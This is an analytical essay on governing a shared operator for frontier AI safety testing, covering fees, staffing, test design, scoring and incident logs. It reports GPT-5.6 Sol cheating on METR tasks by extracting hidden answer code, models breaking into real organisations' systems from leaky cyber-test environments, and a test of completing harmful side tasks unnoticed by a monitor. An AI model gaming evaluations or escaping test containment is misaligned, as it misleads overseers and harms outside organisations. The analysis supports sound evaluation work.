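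These laboratories help show what a capable contractor costs, but they are a poor guide to whether a fee can overcome a conflict of interest, because their operators did not sell the weapons they tested. Even the $79 million fee offered in 2005 would outweigh Company A's $57 million loss only if the board expected to catch weak elicitation more than 70% of the time.

### The environmental auditors of Gujarat

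The Indian state of Gujarat required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. Their sample contained 473 factories, and about half of them, chosen at random, got four changes:

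1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, from a central pool.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeated ones earned more.

In that second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed the same.

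Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of factories as meeting the limit for particles in the air, but 59% of repeat readings were above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some measurements. A joint body that buys tests at the lowest price per test should expect something similar.

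Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors alone can't explain the result. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters discharged cleaner water. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

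Nobody can tell from the trial how much each change contributed, because the factories received them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, a flat fee without rechecks would leave auditors free to take bribes, and rechecks would be less effective if factories could still choose a lenient auditor. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

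Company A develops models and also tests every developer's models, including its own. Random assignment can still help with rivals' models if the joint body has several testers. The board could draw lots among A, a non-profit evaluator and the joint body's own staff, which would stop developer B from choosing a lenient tester. The board would leave A out of the draw for A's own model.

Pay from a central pool carries over in the same limited way. It makes A's fee independent of B's goodwill, but it doesn't remove A's incentive to report mildly on its own model, because the reward for that comes from A's customers and not from the pool. Accuracy pay has the same weakness. In Gujarat, the gap between the best and worst rates was 17,500 rupees, more than a third of the average fee, but the auditors had no product of their own to protect, whereas A would be comparing its fee with the cost of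 a delayed launch.

Of the measures used in Gujarat, rechecks transfer best to AI evaluation, because a saved copy of a model stays the same between the first test and the second, whereas a factory's emissions could change in the ten days or so that usually passed. But elicitation, unlike measuring a pollutant, doesn't follow a standard procedure. A second team that copies A's method will repeat A's omissions, so it needs permission to try harder. If it then gets a higher score, the board has to decide whether A was careless or the second team was unusually inventive. That makes it harder to set pay for accuracy fairly than it was in Gujarat.

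The fall in pollution is the result least certain to carry over to AI evaluation. Gujarat's regulator punished factories, and in the year before the trial it had the water or power cut off at about one in ten of them. A joint body that can't delay a release can't expect honest reports alone to change its members' products as much.

### Where the joint body's money comes from

The researchers raised the money for Gujarat's central pool themselves. A joint body needs a lasting source, and each one brings its own dependence.

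Equal dues are easy to administer and leave no member as the main funder. With a budget of $60 million, each of the five members would pay $12 million, which is a much larger share of a small developer's revenue than of a large one's. Dues based on revenue are fairer in that respect, but if A had half the members' combined revenue, it would pay $30 million and could stop the tests by withholding it. Members can reduce that danger by paying a year in advance. They should also base dues on recent revenue. Dues for 2026 based on the previous year's accounts would have assumed revenue of $4.59 billion for Anthropic, which took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

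A levy is a charge that every developer above some size must pay by law. Developers owe it whether or not they belong to the joint body, so they can't avoid it by leaving. However, a levy needs legislation, and the founders of SAFA plan to open without government oversight. Public money would shift some of the body's dependence from developers to the government of the day. It may also be too little, as the doubts about CAISI's budget suggest.

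The remaining source of funding is philanthropy, which Koivula and Tlaie describe as helpful so far but unpredictable and insufficient. METR takes no money from frontier laboratories, so OpenAI did not pay for METR's review of the Hugging Face attack, and readers need not suspect that METR softened it to keep a client. But METR depended on OpenAI for access to the evidence. Refusing laboratory money may work for one investigation but leave too little to fund several months of testing on every new model.

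Koivula and Tlaie propose an assessment fund meant to combine industry's money with some of that independence. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. They think this would also ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money. The Frontier Model Forum could provide the first capital by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund, and philanthropists could add to it. The fund would set conditions for assessors, such as good security and a record of testing models for weaknesses. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

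The estimated contribution of $10 million to $50 million per company dates from July 2025 and may already be too low. Anthropic has since disclosed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. At the proposed rate of 0.05% of capital spending, the contribution on that total would be about $448 million. The annual contribution would be much smaller, because the commitments run over several years and include leases and purchases that the formula might not count as capital spending, but it could still exceed the original range.

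For Company A, such a fund is best used to pay someone else to test A's models. A would contribute like every other member but have no say in who gets the work.

### Payment terms for Company A

If the board does hire A, it could repay the $40 million in checked costs, add a fixed fee of $2 million and make another $1 million conditional on performance. The conditional payment should depend only on what the board's technical staff can verify without judging a model, such as complete logs, on-time reports, no unrecorded access to rivals' models and results that a second evaluator can reproduce. The work plan already sets the number of tests, so A needs no bonus based on that number.

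The board can pay for open-ended searching by time instead of by results. It might reserve 200 of A's 500 engineer-days for this work and have its own technical staff read the engineers' notes to check that the work was done. A would then be paid for the time even if a clever idea led nowhere.

The board can also measure part of the search. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer randomly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports the change. The technical staff could train a hidden fault into a test model, mix the model in with A's ordinary work and record whether A finds the fault. A small payment for finding planted faults would not encourage false alarms about rivals, because the staff would know which faults they had planted. But A will recognise its own model, so success with planted faults is no evidence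 of how hard A looks for real ones in its own products.

The contract should also set what A receives if the board dismisses it. If A is dismissed without fault, it should keep the fixed fee for the months it has worked and get nothing for the rest of the term. A large severance payment would make members hesitate to use the dismissal power they had negotiated. If A is dismissed for serious fault, it should lose that year's fees and return any earlier fees earned with false or incomplete reports.

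## Who employs and directs the staff

Company A receives the fee, but its engineers decide how long to keep trying to break a model's safeguards. They will listen to whoever sets their salaries, promotes them and can dismiss them. The operating contract can leave all these powers with Company A or give some of them to the joint body.

### Three ways to employ the testers

The testers can remain ordinary employees of A. A can also second them to the joint body, where they work for a fixed period but keep their jobs at A. Or the joint body can employ them itself and have A manage their work.

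| | A's employees | Seconded by A | Joint body's employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires | A, with board approval for a few senior posts | The joint body, from people A proposes | The joint body, with A's technical advice |
| Who gives daily instructions | A's managers | The joint body's head of testing | A's managers, within the board's work plan |
| Who sets pay | A | A, and the joint body repays it | The joint body |
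| Who promotes | A | A, using the joint body's appraisal | The joint body, on A's recommendation |
| Who dismisses | A | A, though the joint body can send a person back | The joint body, though A can ask it to take a person off the work |
| Whom a worried employee can tell | A's managers, unless the contract adds someone | The joint body's head of testing, or A's managers | The joint body as employer, without going through A |

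Leaving the testers with A is the quickest option to arrange, but a worried tester then has to complain to managers who may want the model released. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to the company that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of its newest models during testing, months before the Hugging Face attack. The executives reportedly answered that quick testing was necessary to keep the release on schedule. The lawmakers took that reply from The New York Times, so it is second-hand (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

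Secondment gives testers a different boss for a year or two, but they know they will go back to A. Testers employed directly by the joint body don't have that concern, and they stay if the board replaces A. But direct employment costs more, because the joint body has to match a developer's pay. Testers may also get conflicting instructions from the joint body and A's managers. As a reasonable compromise, the joint body could employ the senior testers and everyone who handles rivals' models, while A lends it the rest.

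### How the national laboratories keep their staff

At most of the US Energy Department's laboratories, the staff work for the contractor, which is often a company that exists only to run that laboratory. The staff usually stay when the department replaces the contractor. The new contractor normally has to offer jobs to nearly all of them on equivalent pay, but brings its own senior managers. When the Los Alamos contract changed hands in 2006, most of the scientists kept doing the same work for a new employer. They could choose between a pension plan similar to the University of California's and a package built around individual savings.

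A could put its testers into a separate company of this kind, and the contract could let the joint body buy that company for a nominal price when A's term ends. The purchase would transfer the employment contracts in one step. Moving the testers into a separate company would not, however, make them independent of A.

The Energy Department also has some control over key personnel, the people or posts that a contract lists as essential. Under its standard clause, the contractor must give notice, explain the change, propose a substitute and get written approval before moving any of them. The contractor can remove a manager immediately for misconduct, as long as it tells the department. Some contracts also reduce the contractor's fee if a listed manager leaves early.

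A joint body needs this clause for the head of testing, the person in charge of rivals' models and the head of security. It would stop A from moving the head of testing to a product team a month before a launch, though it can't stop her from resigning.

### Would AI researchers accept these terms?

Los Alamos is a small town with few other employers for a weapons physicist, and the older pensions rewarded long service. An AI researcher in San Francisco can change jobs much more easily. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, was chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research when he helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR has since hired him. A transfer clause obliges the next operator to make an offer, but a researcher can turn it down and join Company C.

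Retention pay would help keep staff through a handover. If ten specialists earning $300,000 a year each received half a year's salary for staying six months, the cost would be $1.5 million. The board should budget for this from the start, because A has little reason to offer it after losing the contract.

Some researchers may also accept less money for work they consider important. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for slower development, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Jasmine Wang, who signed it while at OpenAI, put the number at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all frontier developers' employees, in a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. A joint body that needed 40 testers would have to recruit only one signatory in 35. But signing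 a letter is much easier than giving up shares, so the letter is weak evidence that signatories would take the job.

### A researcher with $2 million in shares

Changing a tester's employer does not remove her financial interest in A. Suppose a researcher earns $300,000 a year and owns $2 million of A's shares. A finding that lowers the share price by 5% costs her $100,000, or four months' salary. Her colleagues lose money too, and they may know who wrote the report. If a harsh report she writes on B's model raises A's share price by 1%, she gains $20,000.

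**Sale** is the most complete remedy for shares she already owns. If she acquired them for $400,000 and pays 30% tax on the gain, she owes $480,000. She would have owed tax on a later sale anyway, so the cost of selling now is paying the tax early and missing any further rise in the price. US government officials who must sell shares to avoid a conflict can often defer the tax by reinvesting in approved assets, but a private body's staff would not qualify. If A is still a private company, she may have to wait until it arranges a sale. She also can't sell shares she hasn't yet earned. If $800,000 of the $2 million is unearned, the same 5% fall still costs her $40,000.

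A blind trust would let a trustee manage the shares without telling her about its trades. This achieves little at first, because she knows which shares she put in. Until the trustee sells them, her loss is still $100,000, and she may be paying the trustee 1% a year, or $20,000.

**Replacement pay** means giving a tester cash in place of the shares she would have earned. Suppose A normally gives each tester $500,000 of new shares a year. Replacing those shares with cash for 40 testers would cost $20 million a year, half of what A expects to spend on the joint body's work. The board could limit replacement pay to the ten people who design tests or judge results, which would cost $5 million a year. Some of them might still leave if A's share price doubled while their cash stayed the same.

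**Exclusion from some tests** is the least demanding option for a staff member who owns A's shares. But it would have to cover tests of B's models as well as A's, which would leave her with little to do. If most of the team owns A's shares, strict exclusion would leave too few people to run the tests.

People who judge results should sell the shares they own before starting and receive cash instead of new ones. Others can keep their shares if they only maintain software or run tests that a second evaluator repeats. The same rules should cover their spouses' shares and any shares in B to E, which testers may hold from earlier jobs.

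### Going back to A, or on to a rival

Few researchers will accept a secondment without a right to return. A can promise the researcher the same grade, but she may still worry that her managers will hold an unwelcome report against her. Before she leaves, the contract should fix the post and pay she will return to, and tie her pay rises during the secondment to the average for similar staff at A. For, say, six months after she returns, she should not work on products that compete with the models she tested. This restriction will slow some careers, and the joint body should offer permanent jobs to people who would rather not go back.

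Company B may also want to hire her, perhaps only for her skill, but she might write a milder report if she hoped for an offer. She should therefore tell the joint body within two working days of starting serious job talks with any company it tests, and stop working on that company's models.

A longer ban on joining B is harder to impose. California law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. If the five developers instead promised not to hire one another's testers, they could break antitrust law. Google, Apple and four other technology companies had to give up agreements not to poach one another's staff in a 2010 settlement with the US Justice Department. A safer term is three months of paid leave before she moves, which would cost $75,000 and give B's rivals time to release some of what she has seen.

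OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols for outside assessors. A developer can also try to buy the whole evaluator rather than hire its staff. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. A duty to disclose job talks should therefore also cover takeover talks.

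### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The fullest account of what led up to the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

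On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The security staff found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with its investigation. OpenAI dismissed all three researchers a week later. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

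Two of the three AI safety researchers OpenAI fired said the company had cited their contact with outside organisations. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies.

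Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she then opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it immediately and did not share it.

OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for violating clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. Its research leaders wrote of a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described in a public letter, and said that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The company told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.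 A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's email access in itself.

These statements don't identify the information or who received it, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The House Democrats asked OpenAI on 29 October what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. The researchers say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Even if they did, OpenAI could have approved the contacts and still had good reason to object to the channel or to something the researchers said.

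The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to stop working with outside evaluators. OpenAI did not stop, and on 16 November it announced assessments by METR and three other organisations, although critics consider the evaluators' access too limited. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. He is a party to the dispute, but at least some staff have very likely become more cautious.

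OpenAI was the company under investigation in this case, not an operator. But similar disputes could easily arise at Company A, because its testers would know B's secrets as well as A's and would speak every week to the board's technical staff, a second evaluator and rivals' engineers.

### Clauses that protect a worried tester

In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. An operating contract should set similar rules before testing starts. It could let testers take a safety concern to the board's technical staff, the second evaluator or an outside overseer without asking A.

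They also need an approved channel. The joint body can run an encrypted one that A cannot read and that keeps every message. If A later suspects a leak, an independent reviewer can check the record, which would be impossible if the messages had disappeared. This would protect both A and an innocent employee.

A tester must be able to report a problem without waiting to be approached. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, another of its four assessors, OpenAI chooses which employees the assessors can speak to, and in many cases it also approves the members of the assessors' teams. An employee with something awkward to report might never be chosen.

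Before A dismisses a tester, it should have to give her and the board written reasons. It should be able to cut off her access at once, because she may be leaking secrets, but it should keep paying her while an independent lawyer examines the evidence. At a salary of $300,000, a month's review would cost A $25,000. The lawyer should give the board a conclusion without revealing A's secrets to the directors from B to E, and the board should then decide with A recused.

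The Energy Department's rules for contractors' employees provide a fair test for claims of retaliation. An employee must show that reporting a danger contributed to her punishment. The contractor must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. If it can't, the department can order it to reinstate her and give her back pay.

The board itself can reverse the employee's dismissal only if the joint body employs her. If she works for A, the contract can require A to reinstate her or pay her a year's salary and the shares she would have earned, a total of $800,000 in the example. Without these terms, A could ignore the board's decision and lose nothing until its contract came up for renewal. The joint body could also offer her a job.

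The law covers only some of these reports. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, protects frontier developers' safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not those who report to a private joint body. The contract should therefore state that no confidentiality agreement, including one a tester signed with A before the contract began, prevents her from reporting a safety concern to the people the contract names. She should disclose only what they need to understand the concern, and they should have to keep what she discloses secret.

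Model architectures, the internal designs of AI models, are the hardest secrets to handle. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR but excludes architectures because it considers the risk of leaks too high. Yet the researchers OpenAI dismissed had warned about new architectures that could make models harder to understand or control. A tester at A with the same worry needs someone to tell, but giving the board the details would reveal them to four of A's competitors. The contract should let her take the details to an outside overseer, who can warn the board about the danger without describing the design.

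## Who controls the tests

A tester who can speak freely will still report a misleading score if her employer designed a misleading test. Many of the choices that decide a result come before the model starts the test, and others come afterwards, during scoring.

### From a question to a verdict

In the cyber test, A has a model try to break into 20 simulated company networks. The board's standard might require extra safeguards for any model that breaks into at least 60% of them. Getting from a general worry about break-ins to a verdict on one model would then take seven choices.

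| Choice | What A might decide | How it can move the result |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether "breaking in" means reaching one machine or controlling the whole network | Reaching one machine is easier, so scores rise |
| Tasks | Which 20 networks to use from a larger collection | Swapping five weak networks for strong ones could cost a model five successes |
| Model version | The version customers will get, or one without safeguards | The customer version may refuse to attack anything, which hides what it could do |
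| Elicitation effort | One plain instruction, or tools, notes and weeks of work on prompts | Low effort makes a dangerous model look safe |
| Attempts | One try at each network, or ten | More tries produce more successes |
| Scoring rule | Whether a success by an unintended route counts | A few disputed runs can change the verdict |
| Threshold | 50%, 60% or 70% | The same score can pass or fail |

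If a model has a one-in-ten chance of breaking into a particular network on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A developer that wants a low score can truthfully report the result of a single attempt.

The scoring rule can matter just as much. Suppose the model gets the right answer for 13 of the 20 networks, but in two of those cases it found the answer in a file belonging to the test software and never attacked the network. Counting those two as successes gives 65%, counting them as failures gives 55% (11 of 20), and leaving them out gives 61% (11 of 18). The model avoids extra safeguards only if A counts them as failures.

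The board can't avoid this by keeping "scoring" for itself and giving "design" to A. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that developing a test can include writing the elicitation method and assessment criteria as well as the questions.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR ran into the scoring problem in June 2026 while measuring the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To find this horizon, METR estimates how long each of its software tasks would take a skilled person, then works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a job that would take a person ten hours. The model may finish much sooner, because the horizon doesn't measure continuous running time, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

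METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
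|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given; far outside the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. The interval for the middle estimate extends past five years of full-time work, so the data hardly limit how high it could be. This is partly because there are few long tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative tasks.

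METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. That was reasonable, but a board that assessed A's model the same way would be relying on A for the benchmark scores.

The right scoring rule depends on the purpose of the test. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the board wants to know whether a model can complete a long project as instructed, but if the board is concerned that a model might evade the limits people set for it, the cheating is itself a worrying result. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so an operator could change the score by rewriting a sentence of the instructions.

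Suppose the board had set a threshold of 24 hours. METR's standard method would put GPT-5.6 Sol below the threshold, but the interval for that estimate includes 24 hours, and both alternative methods would put the model above it. The result would be inconclusive, and the board needs a rule for inconclusive results. It could require the extra safeguards until a better test is ready.

### Settling the method before the model arrives

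The board should approve a written test plan before A receives a model. The plan should settle all seven choices, including how to handle suspected cheating. It should also set a rule for when testing stops, because an operator that can stop at any time can stop when the score suits it. All five directors have their own models to protect, so they should set one threshold for every developer, well before any of them nears a launch.

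The plan can fix the tools and the minimum effort but not every prompt, because some elicitation techniques require repeated work on each model, as Thurnherr and colleagues note. If a model does something nobody foresaw, A should ask the joint body's technical staff to change the plan, and they should decide before they see how each option would affect the score. If possible, A should also hide from them whose model it is. The board can confirm or reverse their decision within a week, and the record should show the date and the reason.

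If the problem only becomes clear after scoring, that kind of blindness is impossible. A should then report the result under its standard rule and under each serious alternative, as METR did.

A fixed plan also makes it easier for developers to prepare. If they know the exact tasks, they can train their models for them. The board can avoid this by telling all members the rules and the threshold but keeping the tasks secret. It then has to decide who should hold the tasks.

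### Who keeps the questions

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI built to test frontier models. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI paid for the work and commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owns these problems and can see the problems and solutions, apart from a held-out set. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions to anyone else.

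Readers learned late about OpenAI's role in the benchmark. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 but needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, which it got shortly before OpenAI unveiled its o3 model. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems, while Epoch AI put models such as GPT-4 below 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI then named OpenAI as its partner but did not explain who owned the problems or could see them until one of its contractors complained on the forum LessWrong that contributing mathematicians had not known OpenAI was involved.

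Epoch AI acknowledges that many of the mathematicians did not know an AI company was paying, and that it could have told them. The contract was only part of the reason it did not.

The protection against training on the problems was also weak. In a statement on the LessWrong page *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, described it as a verbal agreement. He also mentioned a held-out set that OpenAI had not seen, but that set was unfinished. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that he believed OpenAI's score was accurate, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the held-out problems.

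Epoch AI later said that it was finalising a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. It also promised that in future it would disclose funding and data access from the start. The new set is an improvement, though a developer that has the questions can still pay mathematicians to solve them. Fifty problems are also too few for a precise test. A model that can solve a quarter of all such problems could easily score between 13% and 37% on a random sample of 50.

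The doubts arose because OpenAI owned a test that its own model would take, though this doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems. OpenAI was a funder, not an operator, but an operator could easily end up in the same position. The operating contract should therefore give the joint body ownership of every test written with its money and ban training on those tests.

The joint body's own staff or a non-profit can act as custodian of the held-out tests. The custodian should release questions only when a run begins and keep the solutions and scoring to itself. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the questions will still end up in that developer's logs. The custodian should either run such tests on machines the joint body controls or retire the questions afterwards.

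### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Treating every company's model the same way is harder than it sounds. The best evidence comes from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models. They used models that were already public, relaxed some of the safety filters around them, and published their findings on the same day in August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise, which tested four OpenAI models alongside two of Anthropic's Claude models. In the main test, an agent built on Claude played the user and invented difficult situations over long conversations. Claude also scored the replies, usually without seeing which model had written them.

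They found no model egregiously misaligned, but saw some worrying behaviour in all of them. OpenAI's o3 did as well as Anthropic's best models or better on most tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests. The report's summary groups o4-mini with o3, but its detailed findings place it with the weaker models on many measures.

OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards. On questions designed to provoke false answers, they refused up to 70% of the time, which avoided some errors but made them less useful. OpenAI's models refused less often but made more things up.

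Both companies also found that their own equipment had affected the results:

- Anthropic had built its test software for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of all conversations, almost certainly because of the unfamiliar format.
- Anthropic could not test o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because its software did not support it.
- OpenAI's automatic grader made more mistakes about Claude's answers, often marking a polite redirection as a failure to refuse. After checking by hand, OpenAI judged that these errors explained most of the small gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models on one test.
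- OpenAI's testers had found some of their trick prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models. Claude may have had weaknesses that those prompts could not reveal.

OpenAI's grader made its rival look worse, but its choice of prompts may have made the rival look better. In another Anthropic test, models had to complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing. The Claude models succeeded much more often and so appeared more dangerous. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to test software that did not preserve models' hidden reasoning between turns. A joint body could make the same mistake and wrongly clear a rival's model because of poor elicitation.

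Neither company claimed to have made a precise comparison. Their openness about the errors is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of whether rivals would be fair when more was at stake. The models were already on the market, so no report could delay a launch or expose a secret product. The companies also exchanged results before publication. Bowman and colleagues expect closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because these take so much organising, and they suggest that publishing test materials may spread the benefits more easily.

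The contract should require each model to be tested twice, once in a common set-up and once in the set-up its developer recommends. OpenAI gave METR a guide to its recommended set-up for GPT-5.6 Sol. Promising only "the same set-up for every model" would repeat the problem with Anthropic's software. When the board judges a dangerous ability, it should use the higher score. The developer would prefer a low score on such a test, so the testers must be free to improve on the set-up it recommends.

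The contract can also require at least 20 engineer-days of elicitation on every model, with a record of each method and the score it produced. Suppose that in this time A's engineers raise the score of B's model from six break-ins to 13, while another evaluator raises the score of A's model from six to only seven. A's model may have had little capability left to find. But if the other evaluator tried three methods and A's engineers tried 15, the board should order more work before comparing the two scores.

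### What logs and reruns can catch

Full logs let the joint body check the runs after A has reported them. A run is one attempt by a model at one task, and its log should contain the instructions, every action the model took, the software settings and the score.

The joint body can detect misstated runs without checking every run. Suppose A has misstated 5% of a large set of runs, and the body's technical staff check 60 at random. The chance that all 60 are sound is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%, so the staff have about a 95% chance of catching at least one misstated run. If misstatements are rarer, the staff need a much larger sample for the same chance of catching one.

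| Share of runs misstated | Chance that 60 checks catch at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The calculation assumes that a check always recognises a misstated run. Models don't behave identically every time, so a break-in that succeeded on Monday may fail on Tuesday even if nobody misreported the result. The staff should therefore first check whether the log supports the reported score. When the second evaluator repeats the tasks, it should compare success rates across many runs and not treat one different result as evidence of cheating. The same model could easily score 13 out of 20 the first time and 11 the second.

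A must hand over all its runs before the staff draw their sample, and it must not know in advance which ones they will choose. Runs can easily be missed, as happened at Anthropic. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, looking for cases in which a model had got into real organisations' systems, and found six affected runs. In August, while compiling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found that its search had missed a set of them, which contained another incident, from January 2026. An operator's staff can check for such gaps by comparing the number of logged runs with the computing bill.

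On those figures, a random sample of 60 would have had about one chance in 390 of including any of the six affected runs, and the staff would have had to examine about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance. Random checks are good at finding sloppy or dishonest scoring, but to catch a rare and dangerous event the joint body needs automatic searches of every log and a second group to check for anything the searches missed.

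Sampling doesn't detect weak elicitation. If A gives a model one plain instruction and accurately records six break-ins, no run is misstated, so even 6,000 checks would find no errors. An exact rerun will also give about six, which may make the board more confident in a score that is far too low.

The contract should therefore set aside a fixed amount of the second evaluator's time for trying to beat A's score, separate from its exact reruns. If the second evaluator achieves only seven break-ins, the board can be somewhat more confident in A's result of six, although both teams may have missed the same method.

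### Who answers for a test that goes wrong

Stronger tests can be more dangerous because testers want the model to show its most harmful behaviour. In 2026, models from four developers got into real organisations' systems during cyber tests that involved Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. A supposedly closed test environment had internet access by mistake, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Irregular denied that this was a "sandbox escape", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

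Irregular said that the same issue caused all four developers' cases and that it had told the developers in late July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the affair is therefore mainly about managing a supplier. Irregular is a fairly close precedent for a shared operator, but it had no frontier model to protect, so its case illustrates the risk of incompetence more than of bias. If one operator tests every developer's models, one badly configured environment can put all of them in contact with outsiders.

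Whoever controls the test environment, which would usually be A, should be responsible for containing the model. But A needs information from the others. The tested developer has to say what its model can already do, and the joint body's technical staff should inspect the environment before the model is placed in it. OpenAI has reached a similar conclusion and plans to review how it agrees scope, isolation, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers (OpenAI, 2026).

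Cutting off the internet altogether would not suit every test. CyberScoop reports that Irregular argues controlled access is sometimes critical to a realistic evaluation. A should need written approval from the board's technical officer for each test that uses internet access, and the instructions should tell the model what it may do online. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed internet access in a July test but did not tell the models clearly how they could use it, and some went beyond the intended limits. AISI accepted in its own account that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new".

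Testers have to notice an incident before they can report it. Constantin writes that the incidents Irregular reported in late July had happened in May. The British institute's monitoring picked up unusual activity three days after its test began, and its staff contained it within about an hour. They told OpenAI six days later.

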